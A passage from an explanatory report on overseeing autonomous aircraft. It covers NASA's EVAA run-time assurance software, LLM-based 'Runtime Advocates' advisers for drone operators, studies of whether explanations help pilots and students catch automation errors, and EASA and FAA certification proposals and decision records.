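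### What NASA tested and what became of EVAA

Skoog's slides date the first flight tests of an early form of EVAA, on a small drone, to May 2017. The drone had to follow waypoints, stay out of a no-fly zone and avoid a 600-foot obstacle. Control passed between separate programs when their requirements conflicted. The slides give no success rate.

NASA planned the next phase as four software builds. The first only read the sensors, and the second flew an escape manoeuvre when a pilot threw a switch. The third was to avoid terrain and other aircraft automatically, and the fourth was to add forced landings, route replanning and health monitors. The team intended to test the software on the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically. Because of the pandemic, they used simulators instead, including one that the software lead flew from home.

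In a later account, NASA confirms that the pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests. In simulation, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. Its forced landing system was at least as safe as human pilots flying within line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. NASA gives no figures for either result, and the landing result doesn't cover towns, where the choice of landing site matters most to bystanders.

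The project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), also states that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards in ways that could exceed human capabilities. Such claims are hard to judge without an agreed measure of success. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill, 2022) warns that engineers struggle to assess how well run-time monitoring works.

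NASA placed the software with its technology transfer office. Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that several other agencies received it for possible military and civil use. Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is developing a multi-monitor system with the defence company Shield AI.

*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), Shield AI's own account, describes three sets of flights in 2025. In June the software gave "Pull Up" alerts on a Cessna, and in August it steered a radio-controlled aircraft away from simulated terrain. In November the team put another aircraft between terrain and traffic on its right, and the aircraft escaped with a climbing left turn. Shield AI planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026. Logan mentions neither a Moral Compass nor forced landings, so these flights are evidence about collision avoidance, not about ranking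 harms to people.

NASA researchers have continued to fly related systems. Ancel et al. (2024) describe small-drone tests in which onboard software estimated risks, such as loss of control, and commanded manoeuvres in response to hazards.

### The Intent Manager

EVAA's Intent Manager is meant to show people what the system is doing and why. Hook and Skoog's diagram connects it to voice, sound, lighting and the ground control station. NASA photographed one display in a simulated flight through the Sierra Nevada. It shows the pilot that the aircraft can clear the terrain by turning left, but not by flying straight or turning right, so the pilot has already seen the reason if EVAA then turns left.

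*Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface*, a student research poster by Mikaelian, Samoy and Carrillo, proposes four displays. Two show the available manoeuvres for avoiding terrain and other aircraft, a third evaluates approaching aircraft, and the fourth gives a live view of the whole operation. The students wanted operators to trust the system as much as its performance deserved. They planned simulator studies to measure workload and usability, but the poster reports no results.

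An overseer would need to see the consequences that the Moral Compass compared, including those for the monitors it overruled, to understand why avoiding a light aircraft took priority over avoiding a hillside. A display of escape routes explains only why the aircraft turned left. The software has to calculate the numbers for these consequences anyway, so recording them would be easy.

### Three advisers and an operator

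Hernandez and Cleland-Huang (2025), in *Runtime Advocates*, start from the view that designers can't anticipate everything an operator will need to consider during a mission. Their framework, RAVEN, supports a person supervising a group of emergency-response drones. A large language model writes advice in three roles, each with its own reference documents:

- The Safety Controller draws on military, aviation and NASA safety guidance.
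- The Ethical Governor draws on European data protection law, a transparency standard and Red Cross codes. Unlike Arkin's ethical governor, it can't block an action.
- The Regulatory Auditor draws on US rules for small drones and standards for keeping records.

RAVEN monitors the drones and their surroundings for significant changes. When one occurs, the model selects the relevant roles, writes advice for each and condenses it for the operator. For example, if the wind reaches 22 miles an hour and is getting worse, only the Safety Controller responds. It recommends flying lower and slower and being ready to abort the mission.

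Hernandez and Cleland-Huang refined the prompts on 15 simulated scenarios, then froze them and asked two drone researchers for new scenarios. They report three: a drone with five minutes of battery left that may have to land on a neighbour's lawn, a search for a lost person beside a prison, and a flight near a tall building in gusty wind. They judged that the advice was relevant, that each adviser kept strictly to its role and that the advisers generally agreed.

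The responses Hernandez and Cleland-Huang print are less convincing. For the drone with the low battery, the Safety Controller recommends delivering the payload quickly or landing, and finding a valid landing zone, but it doesn't name one. The Ethical Governor warns against filming private property, although they describe its concern as trespassing. The Regulatory Auditor recommends staying off the restricted property and watching the battery, although the battery is a safety matter. None of the three mentions that the drone could hit someone on the lawn. The advice is also full of variable names from the software, which would slow down an operator with five minutes to act.

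In one scenario, the Ethical Governor recommended switching off the cameras to protect privacy, while the Regulatory Auditor recommended continuing to record as evidence of compliance. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see this disagreement as a strength because it shows the operator a real trade-off. That is reasonable, but in the last step the model reduces all the advice to a short summary, which has to include the trade-off. A summary such as "manage the cameras carefully" would hide the choice the operator needs to make.

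No operator has tested the advice in these experiments, and Hernandez and Cleland-Huang write that they can't yet claim it is useful to operators. They also warn that bias in the model's training data could give the Ethical Governor culturally biased assumptions.

### Losing power near a town

Suppose the cargo aircraft is 600 metres above the ground near the town when its fuel pump stops. It glides at 40 metres a second and sinks at 4, so it can stay in the air for 150 seconds and travel about 6 kilometres. It can reach a school sports field, which is smooth but may have people on it, or a wood, where landing would wreck the aircraft and its cargo. A light aircraft is crossing the path to the wood.

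With the full EVAA design, the integrity checks detect the loss of power and the software starts a forced landing. If its map marks the sports field as likely to be occupied, the software follows a rule that puts people first and steers for the wood. The air-collision monitor takes over briefly to avoid the light aircraft and then hands back control. The turn uses up height, so the software has to check that the wood is still within reach.

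With Runtime Advocates, the remote pilot reads the advice and chooses. She may know something that isn't on the map, such as that the school is closed and the field is empty. But if the advice takes 20 seconds to arrive and she needs another 30 to read it and decide, the aircraft will have lost 200 metres of height and 2 kilometres of range. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang report no response times, so the 20 seconds is a guess.

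| | EVAA | Runtime Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | What the aircraft is doing and which manoeuvres remain | A short summary of advice from up to three advisers |
| Who decides | The software, using rules that people approved earlier | The remote pilot, during the emergency |
| What engineers can verify in advance | The monitors, the switches and the recoveries, within their coverage | The events that trigger advice, but only samples of the advice |
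| What happens if the radio link fails | The aircraft lands by itself, and the pilot may not learn why until later | The pilot's decision can't reach the aircraft, which has to rely on its own software |

The coverage check lets EVAA's designers confirm before takeoff that an acceptable landing site is within gliding distance at every point on the planned route. That distance is 6 kilometres from a height of 600 metres but only 1.5 kilometres from 150 metres, so flying higher may remove the dilemma. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the map, just as the verified ethical agents of Dennis and colleagues depend on the accuracy of their information.

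The two designs could work together. F3269 allows a person to act as either the complex function or the recovery function, so the pilot could choose a site with help from the advisers while a verified landing function waited to take over at the last safe moment. If the wood is 3 kilometres away, gliding there takes 300 metres of height. With a 100-metre margin, the aircraft could circle until it was down to 400 metres, which gives the pilot 50 seconds to answer. If she didn't answer in time, or the link failed, the aircraft would go to the wood.

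### A formula, a ranking or a person

Even the combined design needs someone to decide what the aircraft does when the pilot doesn't answer. Ranking harms in advance is fast and predictable. Residents can read that people come before property, and engineers can test whether the aircraft follows the ranking. But a ranking may leave out how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, as the one by Dennis and colleagues does.

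A formula can take both into account, but someone has to decide how much property damage equals a given risk to a person, and small technical choices can change the answer, as in the patent's scores. Khan and Yairi's weighted utility has the same difficulty. A formula is therefore defensible only if the people who approve it see the decisions it produces as well as its weights.

Leaving the choice to a person lets them consider facts that nobody coded and makes it clearer who is answerable. But the person may not have enough time to choose, which can rule this option out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while its pilot was unconscious. The remote pilot also works for the operator and may feel pressure to save an expensive aircraft, so a public rule set by a regulator could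 protect the people in the town better than her judgement would.

Skoog compares approving an autonomous aircraft to giving a teenager the car keys. Parents do it once the teenager has shown they can follow the rules, and an aircraft could earn the same trust through many tests in hazardous situations. Such tests would show that the aircraft obeys its rules, but not that the rules are good. The comparison also does not settle who is in charge when something unexpected happens. Aerospace America's *Aviation standards group to address automation centric design paradigm* lists this among the unresolved questions of autonomous flight, quoting a 2023 white paper's question about who has authority in an emergency when automation replaces the pilot.

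Much of the disagreement depends on whether designers can foresee the hard cases. They can foresee an engine failure near a town, and the aircraft may have only seconds to respond, so a ranking agreed on beforehand is the better choice there. Separate advisers seem better suited to a drone searching for a lost person beside a prison. Few regulators will have written a rule about how much of the prison yard it may film to find someone who could be dying, and the drone can hover while the operator thinks.

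## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An overseer can accept a wrong output from a vehicle's software or reject a right one. For example, a mechanic may replace a healthy pump because of a wrong forecast, or a remote pilot may cancel a correct override. Explanations improve oversight if people who see them reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. Researchers can test this by giving participants a mix of right and wrong outputs, showing explanations to only some participants, and counting both kinds of mistake.

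Many studies instead ask whether people trust the software, like it or feel they understand it, but the answers can be misleading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a test of software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Users rated their trust in their own marking at 8.4, in the software without explanations at 7.3 and with explanations at 8.8, which the researchers took as a sign of misplaced trust. Faithfulness isn't enough either, since an explanation can match the model's calculation exactly and still persuade someone to accept a wrong forecast.

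### Fifty false alerts out of 59

Serious faults are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 flights in 1,000 have a real fault. A detector that catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of healthy flights raises 9.5 true alerts on average and 49.5 false ones. The chance that any one alert is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{59} \approx 16\%.$$

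An engineer who ignored every alert would be right about five times in six, but would miss every fault.

An explanation can help the engineer tell real alerts from false ones only if it shows something that differs between them. Attributions may not do this, because SHAP can give motor current the same high score whether the pump is worn or the current sensor is faulty.

On 14 January 2015, a false alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. According to *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026), controllers became suspicious because they saw none of the other signs they expected from a real leak. They traced the alarm to a faulty data-handling unit, and restarting it cleared the problem. Air measurements found no ammonia. A chart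 of the readings behind the alarm would have suggested a leak, so to catch the error the controllers needed to know what other signs a real leak would produce.

For the fuel pump, the equivalent sign might be a separate fuel-flow reading. In this invented example, the reading is also low in 90% of real alerts but only 10% of false ones.

| Alerts per 1,000 flights | Real | False | Share that are real |
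|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Fuel flow also low | 8.55 | 4.95 | 63% |
| Fuel flow normal | 0.95 | 44.55 | 2% |

An engineer who opened only the pumps with low flow would inspect about 14 pumps instead of 59, and would miss about one more real fault in every 1,000 flights.

If the flow reading separates the alerts this well, though, engineers should build it into the detector. An explanation is most useful when only a person knows the deciding fact, for example that a mechanic fitted a new current sensor yesterday. Being told that high motor current caused the alert then gives that person a good reason to check the sensor first.

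### Telling better judgement from more agreement

An explanation can also make people agree with the software more often, whether or not it is right. For example, engineers might accept 90% of correct advice and reject 70% of wrong advice without an explanation, but accept 95% of correct advice and reject only 57% of wrong advice with one.

Whether the explanation improves the engineers' decisions depends on how often the advice is right. If 80 out of 100 pieces of advice are right, the engineers make about 86 correct decisions without the explanation and 87 with it. On the 59 alerts above, they make about 43 correct decisions without it and 37 with it. An explanation could therefore raise overall accuracy in a study while making people worse at catching errors.

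Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate judgement from agreement. If $H$ is the share of right advice that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. A higher $d'$, called sensitivity, means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative $c$ means they are more inclined to agree. In the invented example, $d'$ stays at about 1.8 while $c$ moves from −0.4 to −0.7. The engineers have become more willing to accept alerts but no better at telling which ones are wrong.

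### Students choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have measured both effects in experiments with students. On each trial, a student chooses the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission by comparing arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each vehicle, while allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommends one of the two and is usually right.

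Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, compared a simple display with a fuller one that showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. The software was right 80% of the time. When it overlooked a condition such as rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's bar chart, so the fuller display contained the evidence a student needed to catch the error.

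In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 88% of the right advice with the simple display and 92% with the fuller one. They didn't reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and their bias towards agreeing grew from −0.30 to −0.48. In a second experiment, 88 students also accepted more of the right advice, and their rejection of wrong advice didn't change significantly.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across all six, students with the fuller display accepted more of the right advice and had higher overall sensitivity. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, and they leaned further towards agreeing. This result is better than the invented example, because sensitivity rose. However, the improvement came from accepting good advice, and an overseer's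 main job is to stop bad decisions.

Letting students choose when to see the fuller display didn't help. They asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, mostly when a mission looked difficult, and 33 of the 161 students never asked. In the first experiment, they didn't ask significantly more often on missions where mistakes cost them more of their bonus. Remote pilots might also leave a "show reasons" button unused.

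A simple alternative is to show how confident the software is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this on the same task, with software that was right 75% of the time. Confidence information didn't improve how accurately people used the software, although the fuller display did. Confidence figures have done better in studies of other tasks, but they help only if they are accurate. A forecasting model that is overconfident about an unfamiliar fault would wrongly reassure an engineer.

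Most of the 59 alerts are false, but none of these experiments used advice that was mostly wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can stop people from rejecting correct advice when software is unreliable. This would matter to an engineer who had become used to false alerts, but accepting correct alerts is a different benefit from catching false ones.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

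The best evidence from working pilots comes from *Beyond Recommendations*, by Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024). They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, most of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot sat alone at a flight simulator beside a tablet that listed nearby airports and details such as their runways, weather and distance.

In the scenario designed to test whether pilots would catch the software's mistake, a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software favors Hanover, the usual alternative, but does not account for the other Hamburg flights that will also divert there. In the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table, and they counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

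| Version of the software | What the pilot saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The list of airports, once the emergency began | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, with possible problems in yellow or red | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight, but no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Continuous support in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

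Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the mistake as pilots with the basic list. The 95% interval for that ratio is 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be very large or absent. Zhang and colleagues report a significant result ($p = 0.02$), but they used a one-sided test and compared three versions with the baseline. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

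The study also can't show what explanations do by themselves, because no group saw recommendations without the colours that explained them. The colours marked where an airport barely met or failed a criterion. However, they may have misled pilots even when the software recommended nothing, by giving correct information too much weight. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the software marked in red. Pilots with the basic list mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those with colours found the red hard to ignore, although they judged the runways safe.

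An airliner normally has two pilots, and the second might have asked about the traffic. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside to consider the problem themselves.

### Air traffic controllers, spacecraft operators and mechanics

Some professionals can use an explanation to find faults in software. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon calculates the best set of plans for many aircraft at once. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the others that affected the program's decision. It also showed Falcon's plans.

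In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum separation, so they judged Hawk too cautious. In another case, they could see that Hawk should have let an aircraft return to its own navigation, but they couldn't see why it hadn't. They found Falcon harder to interpret because it showed much more information.

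These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues give no error rates or number of participants, and no group worked without the highlights, so the controllers might have noticed the same problems without them. Other researchers have run experiments on transparent tools for controllers, including a 2022 study of conflict-resolution software cited in *Solution space path planning* (2026).

Controlled experiments with spacecraft operators are harder to find. The closest is a user study in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), in which six people tried tools for commanding an autonomous spacecraft and analysing what it had done. Four worked on flight projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the other two belonged to the research team. They role-played a mission over three days using mock-ups that a researcher operated for them. Such a study can help designers learn what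 operators want to know, but it doesn't measure whether they catch more errors.

Controlled tests with working aircraft mechanics are also hard to find, even though mechanics are the intended readers of many failure explanations. In a fairly simple test, researchers could give mechanics old alerts with known outcomes, show attributions for half of the alerts, and record which parts the mechanics chose to inspect.

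To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of false alerts that mechanics reject, a study needs about 290 decisions on false alerts in each group, and more if each mechanic's decisions resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues had eight pilots in each group, each making one decision in the Hamburg scenario. Only a very large effect could show up clearly in a study of that size.

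### Workload and time pressure

People need time to read an explanation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave the vehicle task to 142 students. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without the extra charts and 17.8 with them. The cargo aircraft's remote pilot, who has perhaps ten seconds before the turn, would not have time to finish reading.

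More information can reduce people's workload, however. One group of students saw only the final scores for each vehicle, while another also saw how the software had reached them. The second group took 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 for the first, and rated their workload at 52.9 out of 100, compared with 59.3. Gegoff and colleagues attribute these differences to the simple symbols in the fuller charts. Students who saw only the final scores may also have had to repeat the calculations to check them.

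Explanations may also do little for someone who is already overloaded. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fuller displays didn't make up for high time pressure or competing tasks. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that lets controllers replay each conflict and see which strategy the software chose. Its designers intend the full replay for training and review because they expect it to burden controllers during routine work. This is a design judgement, not a test result, but it fits the fact that overseers have more time in some situations than in others.

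Having to check recommendations reduces the time they save. In Zhang and colleagues' engine failure scenario, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the basic list, and pilots with continuous support about 99 seconds sooner. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone saved no significant time over the basic list. Pilots who also had continuous support decided 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, though this result was uncertain ($p = 0.07$). Many pilots in this group had already chosen a diversion airport in case of an emergency, so a matching recommendation confirmed their plan.

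### Recommendations or help with reasoning

One reason to explain good advice is that people sometimes reject it. In the simulator study that Frost and colleagues summarised, some airline crews passed over the top-ranked runway, and a clear comparison of the weather might have changed their minds. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also cites experiments in which people given fuller explanations accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Explanations can therefore improve both kinds of decision, although the pooled Australian experiments didn't find this.

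The results of Gegoff and colleagues strengthen this case, because people and software did better together than either did alone. The software recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time, and students without recommendations chose correctly 85% of the time. With recommendations, students were right 89% of the time, or 91% if they also had the extra charts.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommendation makes people reason backwards, starting from the software's answer and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. They favour software that instead helps people gather and compare facts to reach their own answer. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the quick overview of information was the most useful thing about the tablet. Only three asked why the software had recommended an airport, while 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach.

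Electricity grid operators already have a tool of this kind, GridOptions, which gives control-room staff evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*). For the cargo aircraft, a similar display could list every airfield within reach, with the chance of pump failure on the way and the number of people under each route.

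The evidence that continuous support reduces errors is weak. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that four of eight pilots over-relied on it, compared with six of eight who were given recommendations. If both displays were equally misleading, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

Gegoff and colleagues tested the idea more directly by showing students the same charts with and without a recommendation. The charts improved accuracy significantly only when students also saw a recommendation, although the researchers had expected them to help more without one. The difference between the two conditions was not itself significant, so this doesn't prove that charts need a recommendation to be useful. Students without recommendations were slightly better at noticing errors in the charts (94% against 93%). They seem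 to have read the charts more closely, but this didn't lead to better choices.

The two studies' results may differ because of the information the software used. In the students' task, every relevant fact was on the screen, and the software usually combined the facts correctly. In the Hamburg scenario, the software left out the traffic, which was the deciding fact. A recommendation draws attention to what the software considered, so it probably does the most harm when an overseer's own knowledge matters most. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, a recommendation could also harm professionals' decisions more than students', since professionals know more that the software leaves out.

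Designers can combine the approaches by asking for the person's judgement first. A mechanic could record a diagnosis from the pump's readings before seeing the software's forecast and attributions. Zhang and colleagues note that such measures reduce over-reliance but that users tend to dislike them. One of their pilots compared the approach to good cockpit practice, where a captain keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an honest opinion. The mechanic has time for this, but a remote pilot with ten seconds doesn't, so she would need the list of reachable airfields in front of her before the pump starts to fail.

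### Testing health and ethics explanations together

None of these studies tests health and ethics explanations together, or asks people to judge an override by an ethics monitor. Zhang and colleagues report that most research on AI recommendations uses simple, artificial tasks with non-experts. Even the general findings may therefore not carry over to a pilot who has to weigh the risk to a town against the risk from a failing pump.

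Ethical errors are also harder to count because people may disagree about which decisions are wrong. In the heart attack scenario, the flight is over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the nearest suitable airport is Casablanca. Four pilots who helped plan the study said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, partly because they expected better medical care. In the study itself, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Some of them said that colleagues often have an unjustified bias against diverting to Africa. If a monitor had flagged a diversion to Faro as biased, researchers would first have had to decide whether the flag was right.

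Researchers could avoid this problem by planting factual errors. In some trials, the monitor would veto a route because of a no-fly zone that had expired, or approve a landing in a field that its map wrongly marked as empty. In others, the pump alert would come from a faulty sensor. Remote pilots would see the health explanation, the ethics explanation, both or neither. The results would show whether two explanations help pilots find the error or whether a convincing account of the failing pump makes them less likely to question where the aircraft is going.

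## What certifiers and investigators need, and what a decision record proves

A certifier has to judge a vehicle's software before the vehicle flies, and an investigator may have to reconstruct one of its decisions years later. Both need evidence that a developer might not keep unless a rule required it. EASA, the European regulator, is writing such rules for AI, but none is binding yet.

### The legal force of Europe's proposals

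EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

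The first proposal is a general framework, and a second will adapt it to particular fields. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on airworthiness, maintenance and drones. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that it had not appeared by 10 September 2026. The comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

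EASA also publishes guidance in a Concept Paper. EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper isn't binding by itself, but EASA wrote in the previous issue, from March 2024, that it may refer to the guidance in an individual certification project. One manufacturer may therefore have to meet an objective that is still optional for the rest of the industry.

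The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, for example, considered that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover explainability or ethics, so it consulted on a special condition for machine learning that draws on an early version of the Concept Paper.

### What EASA asks for

EASA defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the software produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time (quoted in Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). EASA separates operational explanations, for people using the system, from development explanations, for engineers and auditors. If nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

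The table applies EASA's requests to the cargo aircraft with the failing fuel pump. The last column is an illustration.

| Subject | What EASA asks for | What a certifier might check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Information that suits the user and the situation | The pilot sees the 5% chance of early failure before the turn |
| Human oversight | A workable role, with training, alerts, override and recovery | Pilots in a simulator can judge the diversion in ten seconds |
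| Ethics | An assessment that covers unfair bias, privacy and effects on society | The landing camera detects children as reliably as adults |
| Recording | Data for monitoring safe use, reassessing safety and investigating accidents | Engineers can replay a diversion from the stored data |

Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists eight topics for the ethics objectives: the assessment itself, human attachment to the system, personal data, unfair bias, societal impact, environmental impact, gaps in competence and loss of skills. Measuring how often a camera misses children, for example, would address unfair bias. But the list leaves open the hardest question, which is how much risk an aircraft may move from its passengers to people on the ground.

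The proposal also omits many of the aircraft to which this question would apply. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary, reports that the proposal covers only systems that assist people or work under their supervision, and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. If the cargo aircraft chose its own route after losing its radio link, the proposal would probably not cover it.

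An ethics monitor may fall outside EASA's AI guidance for a different reason. EASA does not count a traditional program with hand-written, traceable rules as AI, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog about the opening chapters of Issue 03. A monitor that checks three fixed limits looks like a traditional program, so it would come under ordinary software rules, which don't cover whether the limits are fair.

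### Oversight with no person present

EASA extends the guidance in Issue 03 to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The AI Act still requires human oversight, and mefby describes two ways EASA proposes to provide it. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human.

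Delegated oversight, like the safety monitors of run-time assurance, can enforce only the rules that people thought of beforehand, so it can't detect something that nobody coded, such as the extra traffic in the Hamburg study. Whether this counts as human oversight depends on whether the Act requires human judgement during the flight or only human control over the design. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

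Issue 03 also discusses "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is sensible because demanding too much evidence can keep a life-saving system out of service. But an overall total doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose a landing system saved ten people on board aircraft over several years and killed three more residents on the ground. It would save seven lives overall, but the residents would still have reason to object.

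### The FAA and spacecraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual products instead of a general framework. An applicant and the FAA use an "issue paper" to agree on what evidence a new kind of system needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agreement for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes. The pilot always decides whether to follow the advice, so the network has assurance level D, the second lowest of five. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results.

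Ordinary software tests don't work well on neural networks. Engineers usually check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test achieves full coverage. The FAA therefore wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, its confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. These measurements don't explain the network's decisions to a pilot, although in its 2024 roadmap the FAA does expect people to be able to understand or oversee AI decisions. The FAA also warns there against treating AI as a person, and holds its designers and developers accountable.

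EASA and the FAA both began with static models in less critical roles. An international committee has been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, whose first release was due in mid-2026. It covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the two highest levels. A model that chooses a crash site would probably fall under one of those two levels.

Spacecraft have no equivalent of EASA's proposals. The agency that runs a mission largely sets its own requirements for onboard decisions. European space standards define four levels of onboard autonomy, from following commands sent from the ground to replanning in pursuit of a goal, but they don't specify how a spacecraft's decisions should be explained.

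Launches are different because they endanger the public. The FAA's licensing rules for launch and re-entry allow each launch at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming any one person, and limit expected casualties among the public as a whole to 1 in 10,000 launches. The individual limit is needed because a limit on total risk can let most of the risk fall on a few people. The total limit is needed because the individual limit alone would allow a launch that put a million people at the maximum risk, with one expected casualty. A drone regulator could use the same pair of limits for diversions.

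### How health monitoring earns maintenance credit

A forecast needs stronger evidence when people rely on it without checking it. EASA proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified according to the risk if people rely on it unchecked. A pump forecast that prompts an extra inspection is the first case. If the forecast replaces a scheduled inspection, which is called maintenance credit, the operator is relying on it unchecked.

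Airlines and manufacturers choose scheduled maintenance tasks with a procedure called MSG-3. In outline, they take four steps for each important part:

1. They list what the part does, how it can fail and what happens then.
2. They ask whether the crew would notice the failure, and whether it could make the aircraft unsafe.
3. They choose a task, such as lubricating, inspecting or replacing the part.
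4. They ask whether health monitoring could do all or some of that task's work.

The FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218 explains how an airline can get permission to use health monitoring in this way. The credit applies to tasks that prevent delays or expense, not to tasks that prevent unsafe failures.

Suppose 1,000 pumps in a fleet develop a fault. Inspections catch 90% of faults and the monitor catches 95%, independently of each other. Inspections alone miss 100 faults, the monitor alone misses 50, and both together miss 5. Replacing inspections with the monitor halves the number of missed faults, but it leaves 45 more than using both. The saving on inspections may justify those 45 misses if a missed fault only delays a flight, but not if it can bring down an aircraft.

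The 95% is also hard to establish for serious faults, because they are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, engineers need enough tests $n$ without a miss that

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n \approx 3{,}000.$$

Few fleets will produce 3,000 real examples of one dangerous fault. The misses may also share a cause. The fuzzy tree that forecasts engine life, for example, performed far worse on fan faults than on others, and a fleet that relied on such a model would have the same weakness in every aircraft. A chart of attributions can help a mechanic find a fault, but it doesn't replace this evidence.

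### What the record has to contain

An investigator can test a decision record by replaying it. Engineers feed the stored readings into the same version of the software and see whether it makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the record is missing something that affected the choice, such as a random number or the order in which two messages arrived. For the fuel pump diversion, the investigator would need at least the stored readings, the software version, any random numbers the software used, and the order in which its messages arrived.

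| Contents | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings as they reached the software, with times | What the software could have known |
| Versions of the software, model and map, with all limits and weights | Which rules applied on that flight |
| The diagnosis, and the forecast with its uncertainty | Whether the pump justified a diversion |
| Every route considered, with its scores and any veto | Whether a better route was available |
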